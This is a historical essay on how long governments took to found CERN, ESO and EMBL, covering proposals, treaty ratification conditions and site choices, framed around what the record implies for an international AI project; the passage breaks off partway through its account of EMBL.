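# How long it takes to found an international science organization, and what that implies for an international AI project

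## What happens between a proposal and a working laboratory?

An international science organization is a body that several governments create together to build and run a research facility, usually one too expensive for any of them alone. The best-known example is CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. Some researchers have suggested that governments develop advanced AI in the same way. If governments decided to do this today, how soon could the organization exist?

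In 2017, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called in the *New York Times* for an international AI effort modelled on CERN. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues described a "CERN for AI" as one option for governments, but did not jointly endorse it.

The question matters most to people with *short timelines*, who think transformative AI will probably arrive within a few years. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. If these people are right, an organization that takes decades to found will come too late to shape the technology. Whether or not their forecasts are good, we can learn much about how long governments take to found such organizations from treaties and archives.

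### From proposal to final text

The usual steps, in order, are proposal, agreement on design and cost, choice of site, treaty drafting, signature, ratification, entry into force, construction and first operation. In practice, steps overlap or happen out of order, and different people carry out each one.

A proposal can come from researchers or from governments, and in either case it doesn't oblige anyone to act. The OECD policy paper *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023) contains examples of both. In some, small groups of researchers wanted to pursue a basic scientific question. In others, governments had goals besides knowledge and spent heavily on reaching a formal agreement.

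Scientists and engineers then work out a design, and research ministries and funding agencies argue about its cost. The OECD singles out this conceptual phase as especially difficult and urges funders to pay for it properly. It is difficult partly because national planning tools are poorly suited to projects this large and international, so governments still decide on them case by case. Prospective members also want different things. One may care about the science, another about contracts for its industry or jobs in a region.

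An AI project would start at an earlier stage, because governments would have to choose what kind of project they want before anyone could estimate its price. According to Sastry and colleagues, "CERN for AI" could mean a shared pool of computing power, a project to train the most capable models, a programme for medicine and clean energy, or a laboratory for AI safety research.

Governments choose the site next, because the founding agreement usually names the host. This agreement is the treaty, convention or other legal act that creates the organization and sets its members, budget rules and governing council. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1971) places the seat in Geneva. The *Convention Establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory*, published by the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office in 2023, is the equivalent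 treaty for a giant radio telescope. It places the headquarters at Jodrell Bank in England and the first telescopes in Australia and South Africa. Governments cannot finish articles like these until they agree on a site, but they can settle the details of hosting later. The observatory's council, for example, approves the agreements with the host countries after the organization exists.

Diplomats and government lawyers draft the text. Finance ministries will take time to review any article that commits members for many years. A CERN member, for example, could not give notice of withdrawal until the convention had been in force for seven years, and the equivalent period for the radio observatory is ten years.

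Drafters also choose how much of the funding to settle before anyone signs. CERN's founders attached a scale of percentage contributions to their convention and fixed what each state would pay up to the end of 1956. The radio observatory's founders wrote the rules for contributions into their treaty but left the first funding schedule to the new council, which had to approve it unanimously at its first meeting or as soon as appropriate afterwards. Agreement on cost can therefore come before or after signature, and an early signature may only mean that the negotiators postponed the difficult decisions about money.

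### Why signature does not bind a state

Representatives of the governments then sign the treaty. Many treaties between two states become binding through signature alone, which lawyers call definitive signature. This method is rare in modern treaties among many states, according to the United Nations handbook on the final clauses of multilateral treaties.

States usually give a simple signature, which authenticates the text and expresses their intention to consent later. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is itself a treaty depositary, states that signature subject to ratification "does not establish consent to be bound".

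Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty. It comes after signature because the minister who signs usually cannot commit years of public money or change national law without parliament. The interval gives the government time to win approval at home and pass any necessary legislation before the international obligation begins.

Signing a treaty does have some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general rules for treaties between states, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join, as the United States and Israel both did with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. A state that has signed a laboratory's founding treaty therefore should not sabotage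 the project, but it does not yet owe the project a contribution.

A government completes ratification by sending a signed instrument to the *depositary*, the keeper of the treaty. CERN's founders gave this job to the Director-General of UNESCO, and the radio observatory's founders gave it to the British government. In United Nations practice, the date of deposit is the date of ratification. If a parliament votes in March and the foreign ministry deposits the instrument in November, the state ratified in November. A state that missed the signing period can usually still join by accession, a single act with the same legal effect as ratification.

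### How a treaty takes effect

A founding agreement takes effect only once enough states have ratified it, and its entry-into-force clause defines what counts as enough.

If a treaty doesn't say how it enters into force, the Vienna Convention's default rule requires every negotiating state to consent. The United Nations reports that this rule has never applied to a treaty deposited with its Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve. Drafters instead set a minimum number of ratifications, which varies widely. The International Vaccine Institute's 1996 agreement required three, with no waiting period after the third. The 1983 statutes of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology required 24, including the host state's. Those 24 governments then had to satisfy themselves that the centre had enough money and notify the depositary.

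If a treaty needs only a few ratifications to enter into force, the organization can start early, but perhaps with too few members to pay for it. Requiring more ratifications protects the early members from founding a laboratory that its main funders never join. Drafters can get the same protection by requiring ratification by particular states, or by states that together contribute a set share of the budget. The United Nations notes that conditions of this kind normally delay entry into force.

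The clause for CERN combined three conditions. Seven states had to ratify or accede, their contributions had to add up to at least 75% of the agreed scale, and Switzerland, as the host, had to be among them. The convention would therefore take effect on the latest of three dates:

- the date of the seventh deposit,
- the date on which the depositors' shares reached 75%,
- the date of Switzerland's deposit.

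Suppose five states agree to build a laboratory and will pay 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of its budget, with the 10% state as host. The clause requires ratification by at least three states, including the host, that together pay at least 75% of the budget. If only the three largest payers ratify, they meet the required number and share, but the laboratory still cannot be founded because the host has not ratified. If every state except the largest payer ratifies, the host is included, but the four states together pay only 70%. The largest payer's parliament can therefore block the project by not holding a vote.

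At CERN, too, any state or group of states with more than a quarter of the contributions could delay the convention by not ratifying it, and Switzerland could do so whatever its share.

The radio observatory's founders named the states that had to ratify instead of using percentages. According to the text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the convention would take effect thirty days after Australia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and two other signatories had deposited their instruments. Any of the three named states could therefore hold up the convention alone, but no other signatory could, provided that two of the others ratified. The average speed of ratification is a poor guide to when a convention like this will take effect, because the date depends on the slowest of the states whose ratification is essential.

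A treaty can take years to enter into force after it opens for signature, even when few states find it threatening. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

### From legal entity to first operation

When a founding agreement of this kind enters into force, the organization becomes a *legal entity*, which means it can sign contracts, employ staff and own property in its own name. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's text of the radio observatory's convention lists the powers to make contracts, to acquire and dispose of property, and to take part in legal proceedings. Without such powers, somebody else must order the magnets and employ the engineers who install them.

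The member states' delegates now meet as a council, appoint a director-general and approve a budget. The staff buy or build the facility, often with in-kind contributions, which are components or labour that a member supplies instead of cash. First operation is the facility's first scientific use, such as the first beam in an accelerator, the first observation with a telescope or the first plasma in a fusion reactor.

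Governments sometimes begin work before the treaty enters into force. They can set up an interim body to do the early work, or agree to apply all or part of the treaty in the meantime (provisional application). Either can move construction forward without changing the date the permanent organization comes into being.

### The counting rule

*Lead time* here means the number of years from the first recorded proposal of the shared facility to a stated milestone. Lead times can be compared fairly only if they start and end at the same kinds of event for every organization, so the report lists four dates for each.

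1. **First proposal.** This is the first recorded public proposal of the shared facility. A general appeal for scientific cooperation does not count, and neither does a private conversation that someone remembered later.
2. **Signature.** A treaty may stay open for signature for months, as CERN's did from July to December 1953. The date is the first day on which governments signed.
3. **Legal entity.** This is the day on which the permanent organization acquired legal existence. An interim company may have been able to sign contracts years before, but it does not count. For an organization that rests on a treaty, the date is the treaty's entry into force, even if some members ratified later.
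4. **First operation.** If a laboratory builds several machines, the first one to do science counts, even if a larger one is still under construction.

The starting date needs the most care. Suppose a minister proposes a telescope in a speech in 1990, a working group of astronomers begins to meet in 1998, treaty talks open in 2008, and the organization becomes a legal entity in 2012. Its founding took 22 years counting from the speech, 14 from the working group's first meeting, or 4 from the start of treaty talks. A critic of international projects will count from 1990 and an enthusiast from 2008, and both will be using accurate dates. Under the rule above, the answer is 22 years, provided the speech was public and proposed that shared telescope rather than just praising astronomy.

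Counting from the first proposal includes years in which nobody acted on the idea, while the practical question about AI begins once governments have decided to act. Lead times measured this way will therefore tend to overstate how long a determined group of governments would need. The interval from signature to legal entity does not have this problem, which is one reason to record all four dates instead of a single total. The date of the first proposal is also the hardest to establish. Treaty records are good evidence for signature and entry into force, but evidence of a first proposal usually has to come from an archive or a historian.

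### The six organizations

In the table, founding members are the governments that first signed the founding agreement or, for the European Spallation Source, the states that first joined as full members.

| Organization | What it builds | Where | Founding members |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN (European Organization for Nuclear Research) | Particle accelerators | Geneva | 12 |
| ESO (European Southern Observatory) | Optical telescopes | Chile, with headquarters in Germany | 5 |
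| EMBL (European Molecular Biology Laboratory) | Laboratories for molecular biology | Heidelberg, Germany, and other European sites | 10 |
| ITER (International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor) | An experimental fusion reactor | Southern France | 7 |
| ESS (European Spallation Source) | An accelerator that produces neutrons for research | Lund, Sweden | 11 |
| SKAO (Square Kilometre Array Observatory) | Radio telescopes | Australia and South Africa, with headquarters in England | 7 |

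ITER's member count understates the number of countries involved because the European Union counts as a single member. The OECD describes the project as a collaboration of 35 nations. The ESS differs from the other five in its legal form. It is a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), which the European Commission can establish by decision under a 2009 EU regulation, so its founders did not need a new treaty.

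## How was CERN founded in under five years?

CERN's founders took 4.8 years to get from a public proposal to a legal entity. Raoul Dautry, who ran France's atomic energy commission, read out the proposal on 9 December 1949 at the European Cultural Conference in Lausanne, Switzerland. It was in a message from Louis de Broglie, a French Nobel laureate in physics, who proposed a laboratory that many European states would fund together so that it could attempt work too large for any national laboratory.

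Lew Kowarski, a physicist who helped plan the laboratory from the start, reprinted the message in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961) and noted that de Broglie never mentioned nuclear physics. The message still counts as the first proposal under the counting rule, because de Broglie asked for a shared laboratory and Dautry named nuclear physics in his own speech. A stricter rule could start the count in December 1950, when a meeting of scientists in Geneva explicitly called for a large particle accelerator. The founding would then have taken 3.8 years.

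In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi introduced a resolution at UNESCO's General Conference in Florence. It authorized the Director-General to help countries set up regional research centres and to look into their cost and location. The resolution didn't specify a field of research, but Krige, in *Physics Today* (2004), reports that Rabi wanted accelerator physics to come first.

Once he had a mandate, Pierre Auger, the French physicist who directed UNESCO's work in the natural sciences, assembled a board of physicists in May 1951. Government delegates met in Paris that December. On 15 February 1952, in Geneva, they signed an agreement that created a provisional Council to plan the laboratory and draft its convention. CERN counts eleven signatories. Nine countries signed that day, and Belgium and Norway followed in April and May.

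To take effect, the interim agreement needed five states that would together contribute $100,000. West Germany, the Netherlands and Yugoslavia signed definitively, which bound them at once, so only two more states had to ratify. France and Sweden had ratified by 2 May 1952, eleven weeks after the signing.

The Council finished the convention in another fourteen months. Governments began to sign it in Paris on 1 July 1953, and it entered into force on 29 September 1954.

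| Step | Date | Years since first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal, Lausanne | 9 December 1949 | 0 |
| Rabi's resolution, Florence | June 1950 | 0.5 |
| Interim agreement, Geneva | 15 February 1952 | 2.2 |
| Signature, Paris | 1 July 1953 | 3.6 |
| Legal entity | 29 September 1954 | 4.8 |
| First operation (synchrocyclotron) | 1957 | 7 to 8 |
| Completion of the proton synchrotron | November 1959 | just under 10 |

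The last two rows are CERN's first two accelerators. The synchrocyclotron was a smaller machine of a familiar type, which the physicists wanted quickly so they could start experiments. Accounts of CERN usually date its first beam to 1957. The proton synchrotron was more ambitious, and Kowarski dates its completion to November 1959.

### Nine signatures, then three more

Twelve states founded CERN, but they did not all sign together. CERN's *The European Organization for Nuclear Research is born* says that all twelve signed at the Paris session, and CERN (2014) repeated this in an anniversary press release.

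Only nine of the twelve signatories signed CERN's convention on 1 July 1953, according to CERN's archive. Physics Today's *European Physics Laboratory* (1953) named them a month later: Belgium, Britain, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, West Germany and Yugoslavia. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the establishment of a European Organisation for Nuclear Research* lists the other three signatures: Switzerland on 17 July, Denmark on 23 December, and Norway on 31 December, the last day the convention was open for signature.

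### Why the convention waited for France and West Germany

Kowarski's annexes list each state's share of the contributions and the date it deposited its instrument of ratification. Adding up the shares in order of deposit shows which of the convention's three conditions (seven states, 75% of the contributions, and Switzerland) was met last.

| State | Deposit | Share (%) | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
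| United Kingdom | 30 December 1953 | 23.84 | 23.84 |
| Switzerland | 12 February 1954 | 3.71 | 27.55 |
| Denmark | 5 April 1954 | 2.48 | 30.03 |
| Netherlands | 15 June 1954 | 3.68 | 33.71 |
| Greece | 7 July 1954 | 0.97 | 34.68 |
| Sweden | 15 July 1954 | 4.98 | 39.66 |
| Belgium | 19 July 1954 | 4.88 | 44.54 |
| France | 29 September 1954 | 23.84 | 68.38 |
| West Germany | 29 September 1954 | 17.70 | 86.08 |
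| Norway | 4 October 1954 | 1.79 | 87.87 |
| Yugoslavia | 9 February 1955 | 1.93 | 89.80 |
| Italy | 24 February 1955 | 10.20 | 100.00 |

Belgium was the seventh state to ratify, and Switzerland had ratified in February, so by 19 July 1954 the only unmet condition was that the ratifying states account for 75% of contributions. The seven accounted for less than half. France's ratification alone would have brought the total to 68.38%, but West Germany deposited its ratification on the same day, which raised the total above 75% and legally established CERN.

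France or West Germany could have delayed CERN by about five months by refusing to ratify, but neither could have blocked it permanently. Every state's share was below 25%, so the other eleven could always reach the threshold without it. If France had stayed out and everyone else had ratified when they did, the total would have reached 76.16% on 24 February 1955, when Italy deposited its ratification. Without West Germany, the threshold would have been reached on the same date.

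The provisional Council ceased to exist on 29 September, and the permanent Council first met on 7 October. Between those dates, Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian physicist who had been the provisional Council's Secretary-General, was the sole owner of everything CERN had, according to CERN's archive.

Norway ratified five days after the convention took effect, and Yugoslavia and Italy more than four months after. Neither Kowarski nor CERN's archive explains why. The convention put little pressure on them at first, because a founding state that had not ratified could attend the Council until the end of 1954, and could vote if it had paid its contribution. After that date a new member had to make a special payment towards the capital already spent, and Italy and Yugoslavia missed the deadline. Italy probably did not have doubts about the project, because its government had been the first to pledge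 money for planning, in December 1950. Slow parliamentary business is a more plausible cause, but this is a guess.

### Why it went fast

Seifert, a commentator who wants Europe to host a "CERN for AI", calls CERN an unusual diplomatic success. He may be right, but his essay is weak evidence. He labels it "~propaganda" and bases it on about twenty hours of research. He also says that ratification was complete almost 4.5 years after the Lausanne speech, but Italy didn't deposit its ratification until 5.2 years after the speech. Participants and historians offer better-supported explanations, though some are more convincing than others.

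The physicists behind CERN already knew how to deal with governments. After the war, a United Nations commission on the control of atomic energy called in scientists as experts. Kowarski writes that they learned to work with diplomats there and soon saw that they could use the same techniques for their own ends. Some also held useful positions, Auger at UNESCO and Dautry as a senior official and a leader of the movement for European unity.

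Auger also changed the usual order of negotiation. Governments normally begin by appointing official experts, who argue for their national positions. Auger and Amaldi instead picked consultants who could present the views current in their countries, but who took part in a personal capacity and reported to Auger. The consultants proposed the two accelerators, a small planning budget and an interim organization before anyone formally asked a government to join. When the delegates met in December 1951, they already had a complete agenda.

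Kowarski had worked with these people, so he was not a neutral judge of their importance. But Pestre (1984), a historian who studied CERN's founding, came to a similar view in *L'organisation européenne pour la recherche nucléaire (CERN)*, attributing its success partly to "scientific administrators". He also noted that governments were setting up the first European Community institutions in the same years. This would have made ministers more receptive, regardless of who asked them.

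American encouragement mattered mostly because it removed European physicists' fear that Washington might not tolerate a large nuclear laboratory on the continent. In the late 1940s, officials did not clearly separate particle physics from bombs and reactors. The State Department had authorized Rabi's resolution, and Krige argues that Europeans took it as a sign that the United States would not stand in their way. A participant in the early talks recalled in CERN Courier that some governments had been unenthusiastic about the idea, and described Rabi's speech as a turning point.

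The United States had reasons to help. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, so American secrecy now protected less. The US government also wanted West Germany back inside European institutions, and Rabi named it as a possible member although West Germany had not yet joined UNESCO. Krige adds that American scientists expected to benefit from basic research in Europe, especially as many American physicists were returning to weapons work. The United States did not fund the laboratory, although Rabi asked whether Marshall Plan money could get it started.

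France was among the first to act on the resolution. A month earlier, its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had announced a plan to put French and German coal and steel under shared control, and a shared physics laboratory fitted the same policy. The effects of Rabi's speech and this policy are hard to separate because both favored a shared laboratory and they came within weeks of each other.

UNESCO's role was narrower than Auger's. Because it already existed, he could invite every European member state to a conference without first creating a body to do so. The Eastern European members did not reply, which probably made the negotiation easier, although the resulting group still included communist Yugoslavia. The Florence resolution did not provide enough money for a detailed study, so Auger had to start with about $10,000 that Italy, France and Belgium pledged. A convener with a mandate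 but no budget was enough here because a few governments were willing to pay for the first steps.

The founders also chose their subject carefully. Atomic energy attracted public money, but it brought secrecy and national rivalry. According to Kowarski, high-energy physics was far enough from uranium fission to avoid the secrecy, but close enough that success might still help national programmes. Rabi insisted that the laboratory must not have a reactor, because each government would then put its own interests and its private dealings with Washington ahead of the joint project. The convention barred CERN from work for military requirements and obliged it to publish its results, but let members withhold any information they considered sensitive.

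I think this factor matters most for anyone who wants to copy CERN, because without it the others would have helped much less.

Governments founding an AI laboratory would struggle to separate civilian from military work as CERN did, because the same model can be used for both.

Choosing the site took less than five months. At its first meeting, in May 1952, the provisional Council asked governments for bids by the end of July, according to CERN's *Early beginnings*. It received four, for Copenhagen, Longjumeau near Paris, Arnhem and Geneva, and the planners compared them using the same questionnaire. The Council chose Geneva at its Amsterdam session in early October. Nikhef (2024), the Dutch institute for particle physics, dates the decision to 1 October, while Physics Today's *European Physics Laboratory* (1952) gives 6 October.

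CERN's *Where to build?* attributes the choice of Geneva to its central location, Swiss neutrality during the war and the international organizations already in the city. Kowarski does not list the early choice of site among his reasons for CERN's success, but it probably helped, because the drafters could name the seat and the host nine months before the convention was signed, and the physicists kept working on the accelerators while governments competed for the site.

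Kowarski attributes the quick ratification of the interim agreement to the small sums involved. The convention committed the same governments to spending much more. In early 1953 the planners estimated that the laboratory would cost 130 million Swiss francs over seven years. The convention took fifteen months to enter into force, compared with eleven weeks for the interim agreement. This supports Kowarski's explanation, although the convention also had stricter conditions. But cost does not explain which states were slow to ratify. Britain and France had identical shares, worth about 31 million francs each if the scale of contributions had stayed the same for all seven years, and Britain ratified nine months before France.

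Kowarski was explaining how CERN already had years of concrete work behind it when it legally came into existence, which is a slightly different question. Besides the role of scientists and the cheap first stage, he credited the project's ambition. Auger insisted on the largest and newest machine possible, and Kowarski thought this attracted people in a way that a general plan for scientific cooperation would not have.

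The treaty's drafters set an ambitious goal for the accelerator but left its design open, so the diplomats did not have to wait for the physicists. They specified a proton synchrotron that would accelerate protons to energies above ten gigaelectronvolts, and set no upper limit. Meanwhile, the physicists were working on a new way of focusing the beam that promised 20 to 30 gigaelectronvolts. Outside experts did not approve the theoretical design until October 1953, three months after governments had begun to sign the treaty.

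### What nearly slowed it

Britain was the most important doubter. It had several accelerators running or planned. *The past, present and future of UK-CERN collaboration*, by STFC, the British funding body for particle physics, describes early scepticism among the country's nuclear physicists. The government sent observers to the provisional Council but did not join. In October 1952 a minister told Parliament that the government had not "so far deemed it necessary" to become a formal member (Hansard, 1952).

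British officials became more active after Amaldi visited London that December. In January 1953 Sir Ben Lockspeiser, the head of the government's research department, took a leading part in the Council's discussions of the draft convention and the division of costs. Britain signed the convention on the first day and was the first to ratify it. Its hesitation caused no visible delay, but if it had refused to join, the other eleven states would have had to pay almost a third more to build the same laboratory.

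The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was among those who wanted to develop CERN around an existing centre, notably Copenhagen, where he had his institute. Many experts doubted that governments could build a major laboratory from nothing. The Council put Bohr in charge of a theoretical physics group. It chose Geneva for the accelerators but kept the theoretical work in Copenhagen for about the first three years. The disagreement did not delay the choice of site.

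Opposition in Geneva came closest to disrupting the timetable. Opponents feared the laboratory would compromise Swiss neutrality and make the city a bombing target in a war. Commune de Meyrin's *1954. Le CERN s'installe à Meyrin*, a history from the municipality where CERN now stands, reports that supporters stressed the laboratory's peaceful purpose and its value to the local economy. They also pointed out that Zurich already had small accelerators in its city center.

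The canton of Geneva voted on the laboratory on 28 and 29 June 1953, with 16,539 votes for CERN (69.3%) and 7,332 against. Accounts differ on the question put to voters. The 1953 report in Physics Today describes a bill to prohibit the laboratory, while Meyrin's history describes a vote to accept it. Delegates were due to sign the convention in Paris two days after the vote, and they would have had to reconsider the site if CERN had lost.

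## Why did ESO and EMBL take more than ten years?

ESO and EMBL both took more than twice as long as CERN to become legal entities, even though their founders could copy CERN's convention. ESO took 10.6 years and EMBL about 11.5, compared with 4.8 for CERN.

| Step | ESO | Years | EMBL | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 21 June 1953 | 0 | December 1962 | 0 |
| Signature | 5 October 1962 | 9.3 | 10 May 1973 | 10.4 |
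| Legal entity | 17 January 1964 | 10.6 | 4 July 1974 | 11.5 |
| First operation | 1966 | about 13 | 1974 | 11 to 12 |
| Main telescope or own building | November 1976 | 23.4 | 1978 | 15 to 16 |

The starting dates are the weakest entries, because neither proposal was fully public. Walter Baade, a German astronomer who worked in California, proposed a joint observatory to a small group at Leiden in the Netherlands. Blaauw, who attended the discussion and later ran ESO, reconstructed it from its minutes in *ESO's Early History* (1991). Twelve astronomers issued a signed statement seven months after the discussion, so a strict reading of the counting rule would shorten ESO's founding time by seven months.

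EMBL's first proposal came from a conversation at CERN between the biologists John Kendrew and James Watson, the physicist Leo Szilard and CERN's Director-General, Victor Weisskopf, according to Papanikolaou and Stanescu in *Remembering the moment EMBL was established*. Kendrew wrote the proposal down in 1963, and counting from then instead would shorten EMBL's founding by a year at most.

The historian Cassata (2026) challenges the EMBL date more seriously. In *Between CERN and Cold Spring Harbor*, he argues that biologists designed the laboratory between 1967 and 1971, and that earlier accounts concentrate too much on the early 1960s. If we start counting in April 1967, when Kendrew's plan went before government delegates, the founding took 7.2 years, still one and a half times as long as CERN's. The table keeps 1962 as the start because the counting rule includes years in which an idea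 made little progress.

### How much time could a ready text save?

Jan Bannier, who ran the Dutch science foundation, and Gösta Funke, who held a similar post in Sweden, wrote ESO's first draft convention for a meeting in November 1954. Both men sat on CERN's Council. CERN Courier's *ESO and CERN* (2012) describes this draft as close to the CERN Convention. According to Blaauw, the main borrowing from the CERN Convention came later, in a new draft that Bannier presented in July 1960.

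Under the final text, each ESO member sent two delegates to a council and had one vote. Members paid in proportion to national income, up to a ceiling. The two organizations became so similar that governments often sent the same delegates to both councils.

Europhysics News' *European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (1973) reported at the signing that EMBL's founders had also modelled their agreement on CERN's. The text in the Irish Treaty Series' *Agreement Establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2007) supports this. It has the same kind of council and the same link between contributions and national income, and it makes states that join later pay towards capital already spent. Its entry-into-force clause also combines CERN's three conditions: a majority of the ten founding states had to ratify, the host had to be among them, and their contributions had to reach 70% of the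 total.

Copying these articles could have saved little more than a year, because CERN's provisional Council wrote the original convention in fourteen months.

ESO probably saved less than that. French officials began working on the wording late in 1960, and the governments then had trouble agreeing on a German version. Late in 1961, when everyone thought the text was finished, French and German officials disagreed over how it divided the contributions. The Hamburg astronomer Otto Heckmann got this settled by the end of March 1962. The work had taken well over a year, although most of the text already existed. Even when negotiators can copy a rule for sharing costs, each finance ministry still has to work out what it will pay under that rule.

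Blaauw blames the delay more on the governments' doubts about paying for an observatory at all than on the contents of the convention. In the 1950s almost every government thought it had to support nuclear physics, while astronomy had no obvious use.

### ESO waits for France

Baade's proposal was meant to be quick to carry out. He wanted a reflecting telescope with a mirror about 3 metres across and a Schmidt telescope, which photographs wide areas of sky. Designs for both already existed in California. The Leiden group estimated that the observatory would cost $2.5 million to build and $100,000 a year to run.

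In January 1954, astronomers from Belgium, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany called for a joint observatory in South Africa. They expected to complete it within ten years and hoped an agreement between learned societies would make a treaty unnecessary.

That plan worked only while the project was cheap. National research councils paid for the early work from year to year, and ESO's whole budget for 1959 and the first half of 1960 was $32,346. The astronomers planned larger site tests and some observations for the next eighteen months, at an estimated cost of $363,000. Research councils couldn't promise sums like this on annual budgets, so in July 1960 Bannier told the committee that governments would have to sign the convention. His first draft, written almost six years earlier, was not for an agreement between governments.

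By then Britain had largely withdrawn. A British astronomer attended a meeting of the ESO committee in April 1957, but none attended again until 1961. The British preferred a telescope in Australia, shared with the Commonwealth. In July 1960 Richard Woolley, the Astronomer Royal, told the Dutch astronomer Jan Oort, who led the committee, that Britain would favour a European telescope only if the Commonwealth one proved impossible. He also wanted each country's votes and observing time to match its payments. ESO's draft gave every member an equal vote, as CERN's convention did. The CERN template may have been an obstacle on this point, though the two sides never negotiated it. Britain joined ESO in 2002.

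Without Britain's contribution, France and West Germany each had to pay about a third of the costs. West Germany was prospering and seldom caused financial difficulties. France was fighting a war in Algeria, and its governments rarely lasted long.

In August 1957 André Danjon, the director of the Paris Observatory, warned his colleagues that the finance ministry would probably oppose the project. He could not find French money even for the site tests of 1957 and 1958. The committee drew up budgets with and without France and discussed a German guarantee to cover the gap, but the guarantee never took effect. No French representative came to the committee's meeting in Belgium in late 1958.

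The Ford Foundation, an American charity that had turned down an earlier approach from Oort, improved the project's chances in October 1959 by offering $1 million. The offer depended on at least four of the five remaining countries signing the convention. Astronomers then expected to spend $5 million on construction, so the grant equaled an average member's share.

Within weeks, French science and finance officials had agreed to discuss the observatory. Blaauw thinks the grant very likely prompted this, and the timing supports him. But the signature came only three years later. The astronomers could not spend the money in the meantime, because the foundation did not transfer it until September 1964.

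Danjon's letters from early 1960 show how political turmoil and changes of minister delayed ESO. The education minister had prepared the matter for the cabinet but resigned around Christmas, and the finance minister left as well. A revolt in Algiers followed, and the next education minister took up his post late because he was negotiating with African states. Danjon then had to explain the project to a new set of officials. On 1 March Oort wrote that worry about ESO had kept him awake half the night. Later that year Danjon compared himself to Sisyphus, noting that four ministries had a part in the decision and three of them had changed since January.

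The partners had agreed from the start that France, the slowest of the governments, would invite the others to the signing, and that the French text would be the basic one. The other governments could still have tried to go ahead. In the summer of 1960 Oort and Heckmann discussed a Dutch invitation combined with German money, but did not find the idea promising.

In September 1962, Danjon wrote to Oort that astronomy was truly the school of patience. The five countries finally signed in Paris two weeks later, on 5 October.

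### Who ratified ESO's convention, and when?

ESO's convention could take effect only after four states that together paid at least 70% of the contributions had ratified it, so France and West Germany each had a veto. At CERN, only Switzerland had one, as the host.

The two available lists of ratification dates disagree in places. One is Blaauw's, and the other comes from the Swiss government's treaty record, in the *Convention portant création d'une Organisation européenne pour des recherches astronomiques* (1962).

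| State | Blaauw's date | Swiss record |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 21 March 1963 | 12 June 1963 |
| Sweden | 4 November 1963 | 4 November 1963 |
| West Germany | 10 November 1963 | 5 December 1963 |
| France | 17 January 1964 | 17 January 1964 |
| Denmark | 23 August 1967 | 24 August 1967 (accession) |
| Belgium | 2 October 1967 | 2 October 1967 |

Blaauw may have recorded the dates some states approved the convention at home, while the Swiss list gives the dates they deposited their instruments of ratification. Either way, France was the fourth state to ratify, and ESO became a legal entity the day France ratified.

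Ratification had taken fifteen months, about the same as at CERN. The whole difference between the two organizations had therefore arisen before anyone signed.

Belgium signed on the first day and ratified five years later. Denmark, which had not signed, joined about six weeks before Belgium ratified. Belgium's late ratification did not delay the convention, because the other four signatories had met both conditions without Belgium.

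### Did the search for a site delay ESO?

The search for a site had little effect on ESO's founding date. ESO's astronomers tested sites in South Africa, with interruptions, from late 1955 until mid-1963, then built their observatory in Chile.

South Africa had seemed the natural choice because it had the best observing conditions then known, and several European observatories already had stations there. American astronomers began to explore the Chilean Andes in 1959, and two of ESO's site testers followed in November 1962, a month after the signing. They found longer spells of clear weather and smaller temperature changes at night than in South Africa. The committee voted unanimously for the Andes in November 1963, and ESO chose the mountain of La Silla the following May.

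The convention required only a site in the southern hemisphere, so the drafters did not have to wait for the astronomers to choose one. The astronomers also chose a different continent for the site while parliaments were still ratifying the convention, without any change to its text. The site tests affected the founding mainly through their cost, which France could not meet in 1957 and 1958, and which later made a treaty between governments necessary.

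They may have delayed the telescopes more. ESO began construction in Chile in 1964 and opened the road up La Silla in March 1966. The first telescope there is usually dated to 1966, but this date is less certain than the treaty dates. Chile's president inaugurated the observatory on 25 March 1969. By 1970 astronomers were using several medium-sized telescopes, including a 1-metre and a 1.5-metre reflector, according to *The European Southern Observatory* in Europhysics News.

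The large telescope took much longer. Its planned mirror had grown from 3 metres to 3.6, partly because American experience showed that the observer's cage in a 3-metre telescope was awkward for larger astronomers. By 1969 ESO's members were worried about the slow progress, and the ESO Council turned to CERN, whose engineers knew how to manage projects of this size. Under an agreement of September 1970, ESO set up a telescope division at CERN that grew to about 40 people.

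The telescope first observed the sky on the night of 7 November 1976, more than 23 years after Baade proposed saving time by using an existing design. According to CERN Courier, Charles Fehrenbach, a French astronomer involved from the early years, later credited the move to Geneva with saving ESO. CERN's engineers probably helped ESO more than CERN's convention did.

### Did biology need a central laboratory?

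Astronomers could point to a telescope that none of their countries could afford on its own. In *Reflections by Sir John Kendrew* (2017), an interview from EMBL's archive, Kendrew recalled that CERN's accelerator had been a great political advantage and said the trouble with biology was that "there was no big machine."

Kendrew tried to get round this in his 1963 proposal by arguing that biology's equivalent of an accelerator was a group of specialists with different techniques. Few countries could afford the whole group, though they might afford any one of the specialists. His five-page draft listed fourteen research groups and at least 150 scientists, with start-up costs of about $5 million and running costs of $2 million a year.

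European biologists discussed the plan at Ravello, Italy, in 1963. The British geneticist Conrad Waddington suggested that they also organize fellowships, courses and meetings. The biologists adopted both ideas and founded the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of scientists, in July 1964 to pursue them.

Kendrew remembered Waddington's programme as much easier to sell to politicians. When EMBO asked governments for money in 1965 and 1966, it put the fellowships and courses first and postponed the laboratory. Some of EMBL's long lead time was therefore the biologists' own choice.

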